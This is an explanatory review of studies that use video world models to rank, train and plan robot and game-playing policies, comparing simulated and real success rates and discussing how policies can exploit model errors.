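Errors in the model matter more when training policies than when ranking them, because a training algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest in the model. For example, a model might wrongly show a cup jumping into the gripper whenever the hand approaches from the left. The policies an engineer wants to rank may never approach from the left, in which case the error doesn't affect the ranking. But a policy trained in the model will learn to approach from the left and rely on the error.

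Planning also selects the best-looking option, but usually from a limited number of candidates. If a robot carries out only the start of its plan and then looks again, it replaces the generated frames with a real one before errors build up. A planner can therefore cope with a constant bias and with drift later in a rollout, but the model must still show correctly how the candidates differ.

### Ranking Gemini policies in Veo

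Real trials are expensive, and an engineer needs about 350 of them per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google's Veo 2 video generator to rank eight versions of a Gemini policy for a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned Veo on robot recordings to generate the views from four cameras together, given a sequence of commanded robot poses. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated frames. This is a harder test than the one used by Li and colleagues, who replayed recorded paths and found a correlation of 0.96 using action flow.

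The test covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately and rose with the real rates, but were consistently lower.

The researchers also tested conditions that differed from the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to the first frame. They then built the same scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most, followed by new backgrounds and then toys. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, though over only a handful of conditions. Comparing policies was hardest with new objects, because all five policies in this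 part of the study did badly.

The team ran more than 1,600 real trials in total, which makes this one of the better-supported results in the field. But it covers a narrow range, because all eight policies belong to one family and the tasks are short. Choromanski and colleagues also report that contact with small objects remains difficult. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

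A simulator can also be useful without accurate success rates. The researchers generated scenes with hazards and looked for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved the gripper into a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The policy behaved the same way when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. These examples show that the model can be used to find real dangers, but not how many would be missed.

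### WorldGym and policies that behave unusually

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes an early version of a system now called WorldGym. Its video model takes actions as raw vectors of numbers, and GPT-4o judges from the generated frames whether the robot completed its task.

They compared the video model with the LIBERO simulator using OpenVLA, a policy that had also supplied some of the video model's training data. The video model underestimated the policy's performance on all four groups of tasks. When they added random noise to the policy's actions, the model overestimated the performance of every noisy version. The first row below is the average of the four groups.

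| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With a little noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With the most noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the video model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But the table also shows a more serious problem, which is that the model scored a policy that almost always fails above one that succeeds two-thirds of the time. The uncertainty on the 0.50 is large (±0.15), so the reversal could be chance, but the model's scores clearly failed to separate a good policy from a very bad one.

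Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, can't explain much of this, because it recognised 95% of successful LIBERO videos and almost never labelled a failure as a success. More likely, the video model generates successful outcomes for actions that were rare in its training data, which fits the failures on off-expert actions that Chen and colleagues later measured with WorldEcho.

The later version, *WorldGym* by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, did better on more ordinary comparisons. It tested three policies for real robots, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X. The main set of tests has 17 tasks with ten starting pictures each, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses it. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.78, according to Paper Notes' summary of the paper. The system also preserved the ranking of different versions, sizes and training checkpoints of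 policies. With only three policies, though, a random order would be right one time in six.

Later studies report much higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (ICML 2026) evaluated eight general-purpose policies in 4,188 rollouts. Its scores correlated at 0.989 with those from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports 0.986 for the company's own model on a subset of RoboArena policies. Part of the improvement over WorldGym may come from comparing one overall score per policy, since errors on individual tasks can cancel out. Runway says its study tests how policies rank, and that predicting absolute success rates needs more work.

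High correlations between simulated and real results are good evidence for policies like those tested. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Results for the noisy versions of OpenVLA suggest that misranking can occur even when a policy isn't designed to exploit such flaws.

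### Dreamer 4 and the search for diamonds

Getting a diamond in *Minecraft* takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 keyboard and mouse actions. The player has to collect wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to do this from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. DIAMOND's agents, by contrast, regularly collected new data from the real game.

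First, the researchers train the world model to predict video from keyboard and mouse actions. Next, they add a policy that imitates the players and a reward model that predicts whether a task has succeeded. Finally, they train the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using the reward model to score its attempts.

The design guards against false success in three ways. The world model learns from ordinary stretches of play as well as successful ones, because training it only on successes would make its predictions too optimistic. Training penalizes the policy for moving too far from what human players do, which keeps it in situations covered by the world model's training data. The world model also never receives the current task. If its input included the task of making a pickaxe, it could learn to show a pickaxe whatever the agent did.

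The agent then played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game and found diamonds in 0.7% of them. This rate is low, but Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds after learning from recordings alone. The result for the iron pickaxe, a necessary step towards diamonds, is more informative. Dreamer 4 made one in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built on the Gemma 3 vision-language model that learned only by imitation. Practice in the world model also beat imitation when both started from the same pretrained world model, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the step. This comparison is the best evidence that the generated practice itself helped.

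People also tested the model's rules by playing inside it. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis. Oasis often added large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. The paper calls it "far from a full clone of the game". Evidently a policy can learn useful behaviour in an incomplete copy, provided that it stays close to situations the model predicts well.

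With action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved 85% of the improvement in frame accuracy that it gained from labels for every hour. But these labels were for a fixed set of keys and mouse movements, which are much easier to cover than sentences.

### Ctrl-World and selected successes

In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried a more cautious form of training with a real robot arm. Their model learned from 95,599 recorded attempts, about a fifth of them failures, in 564 scenes. It takes the arm's future poses as actions and predicts the views from two fixed cameras and one on the wrist. The wrist view helps show whether the gripper has touched an object.

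The first test compared three policies in the model on tasks such as folding a towel and closing a laptop. The policies went for the right object about as often in the model as in reality, but they finished the task less often in the model. One reason is that real policies often try again after a failed grasp, and the model sometimes didn't show this. It also handled collisions and sliding objects poorly.

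To improve one policy, π0.5, researchers gave it unfamiliar objects and instructions. Because the policy tends to do the same thing every time, they varied its behaviour by rewording the instructions or starting the arm in a different position. They generated 400 attempts per task, and people selected 25 to 50 that looked successful. After the policy trained on these, its success rate on the new tasks rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

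The gain is large, but the method places lower demands on the video model than Dreamer 4 does. The policy could already grasp and move things, and mainly had to learn which object on the table a word such as "glove" referred to. It could learn this from a video of the arm reaching for the glove, even if the physics of the grasp was slightly wrong. People also removed the attempts that looked wrong, so the policy couldn't exploit obvious flaws. Guo and colleagues don't expect the model to be accurate enough to improve physical skill on familiar instructions.

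Chen and colleagues' later work supports this caution. Training with Ctrl-World made a policy much worse until they filtered the videos. When a model's physics is unreliable, its videos evidently need strict filtering before a policy trains on them.

### Planning with imagined views

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether video models help an agent decide what to do next. The agent proposes several plans, a video model generates what each would look like, and the agent carries out the plan whose video shows the best result. It then takes a new picture and starts again. The test covers four kinds of task: recognising a partly hidden object (551 episodes), finding the place shown in a picture (144), answering questions about a building (184) and moving objects with a robot arm (200). All four run in conventional simulators, so they test transfer to another simulator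 rather than to reality.

A program converts each plan into text, camera positions or low-level actions, depending on which input the model takes. The text comes from a fixed template that always uses the same phrase for each basic action. The table gives some results for two of the tasks.

| Agent and video model | Input to the video model | Objects recognised | Places found, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
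| Simple rules, no video model | none | 39.0% | 3 |
| Simple rules, adapted SVD | actions | 60.6% | 30 |
| Simple rules, adapted Wan2.1 | actions | 63.0% | 33 |
| Vision-language model, no video model | none | 50.3% | 51 |
| Same, with Navigation World Model | trajectory | 57.4% | 58 |
| Same, with LTX-Video | text | 56.1% | 53 |
| Same, with unadapted SVD | image | 57.7% | 58 |

Video models clearly helped, especially the simple agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual quality alone doesn't lead to success and that controllability matters more. They also found that additional training on recordings with actions helped more than switching to a better video generator. In the table, Wan2.1 has about nine times as many parameters as SVD (Stable Video Diffusion), but after both had this training, Wan2.1 found only three more places. Similarly, in *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for robots,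 the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but did much less well on measures specific to robots.

The last row fits this conclusion less well. The paper lists unadapted SVD as controlled only by an image, yet the agent found as many places with it as with a model that takes a trajectory. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something other than accurate control, such as extra views that help the agent recognise an object. The two extra places found with LTX-Video are too few to show anything about text as an action interface.

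### Tiresias and written goals

In *Tiresias*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to pass a parked van and stop at a white door. The agent has to produce a sequence of numerical movements that fulfils the instruction. Their benchmark combines 142,987 episodes from 15 datasets of robot navigation, robot arms, games and driving.

The agent first generates 128 candidate paths using the instruction but not the picture. A small network selects the eight that best fit the instruction, and a video model based on Wan2.2 generates what the agent would see along each. A second network scores these videos, and the agent chooses a path by combining both networks' scores.

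The agent scored 63 on new episodes from familiar datasets and 51 on datasets left out of training, nine points above the best rival in both cases. The scores combine two measures of how closely the chosen path matched a recorded one, so an agent that took an equally good route around the other side of the van would lose points. They aren't percentages of completed tasks, because nobody executed the paths.

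An experiment on familiar datasets tested how much the generated videos help the agent choose a path. With the same eight randomly chosen candidates, the agent ended near the right place 30% of the time when it scored only the paths, 31% when it added a scorer that received the starting picture but no video, and 39% when it scored both the paths and the videos. The videos therefore contained useful information about which path to take. With the full set of 128 candidates, scoring the videos raised the rate from 53% to 60%.

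Wu and colleagues give the video model the written instruction as well as the path, while Dreamer 4 deliberately hides the task from its world model. In one example, the bathroom and sinks mentioned in the instruction appear in the video only when the model receives the text. The model may be using the words to fill in a room that isn't yet in view, or it may be showing the goal just because the text mentions it. If the sinks appeared for every path, a planner couldn't use the videos to choose a path that reaches them.

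### What these results say about simulation

The studies differ in what they asked the video model to do and in how directly they checked the outcome:

| System | Use | Action given to the video model | Where researchers checked the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | Ranking | Robot poses | Real robots |
| WorldGym | Ranking | Number vectors | LIBERO and real robots |
| Ctrl-World | Ranking, training | Arm poses | A real robot |
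| Dreamer 4 | Training | Keys and mouse | *Minecraft* |
| World-in-World | Planning | Template text, camera positions or low-level actions | Conventional simulators |
| Tiresias | Planning | Numerical movements, plus the instruction | Recorded paths |

None of them tested open-ended written actions. The Veo study did include misspelt and translated instructions, but these went to the policy, and Veo received only the resulting poses. WorldGym rejected text after an experiment with moving blocks, in which encoding the numbers with a language model worked for one block but lost precision over long rollouts with three. This is a toy example, and LaLa-World has since had better results with numbers in text, though it predicts features instead of video.

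The evidence that results carry over is strongest for ranking similar policies on short tasks. Someone choosing between two versions of a policy could reasonably use a video model, as they would a simulator, to decide which to try first. Successes in training depend on keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour or on having people select the videos. Video models have also improved planning, but the studies measured those gains in other simulators or against recordings.

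Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, that world models can replace conventional simulators for interaction and control in specific scenarios, but still fall short on guaranteed physics, long reproducible runs and access to the state of the world. Of the 163 papers that present a system, only six let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while it runs. This lack of access matters for all three uses because a conventional simulator can report that the cup is on the shelf, whereas a person or another model has to judge this from generated pictures and may be fooled by a convincing mistake.

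### Predictions before real trials

In a stronger test, the builders of a video model would publish a predicted success rate for every policy and task before any real trial. An independent group would choose the policies, including some close in ability and some that behave strangely, like the noisy versions of OpenVLA. The predictions would have to beat a simpler method, such as ranking policies by how closely their actions match human demonstrations.

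The group would then train one policy inside the model and test copies of it on a real robot at regular intervals. If the simulated success rate kept rising while the real one levelled off or fell, the policy would be learning the model's mistakes. Engineers could use the point where the two rates diverge to judge how much training the model can support. Much of the equipment already exists, since *World-Gymnast* (2026) combines training inside WorldGym with trials on real arms through AutoEval, a service in which another policy resets the scene after each attempt.

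Researchers could test written actions in a similar way without a robot. People who had never seen the training data would write down things to attempt in a kitchen, such as opening a tight jar with one hand or sliding a full mug across the table by its handle. They would describe only the attempt, not the outcome. Volunteers wearing cameras would try each action many times, and the video model would predict from the same starting pictures how often the jar opens and how often the mug spills.
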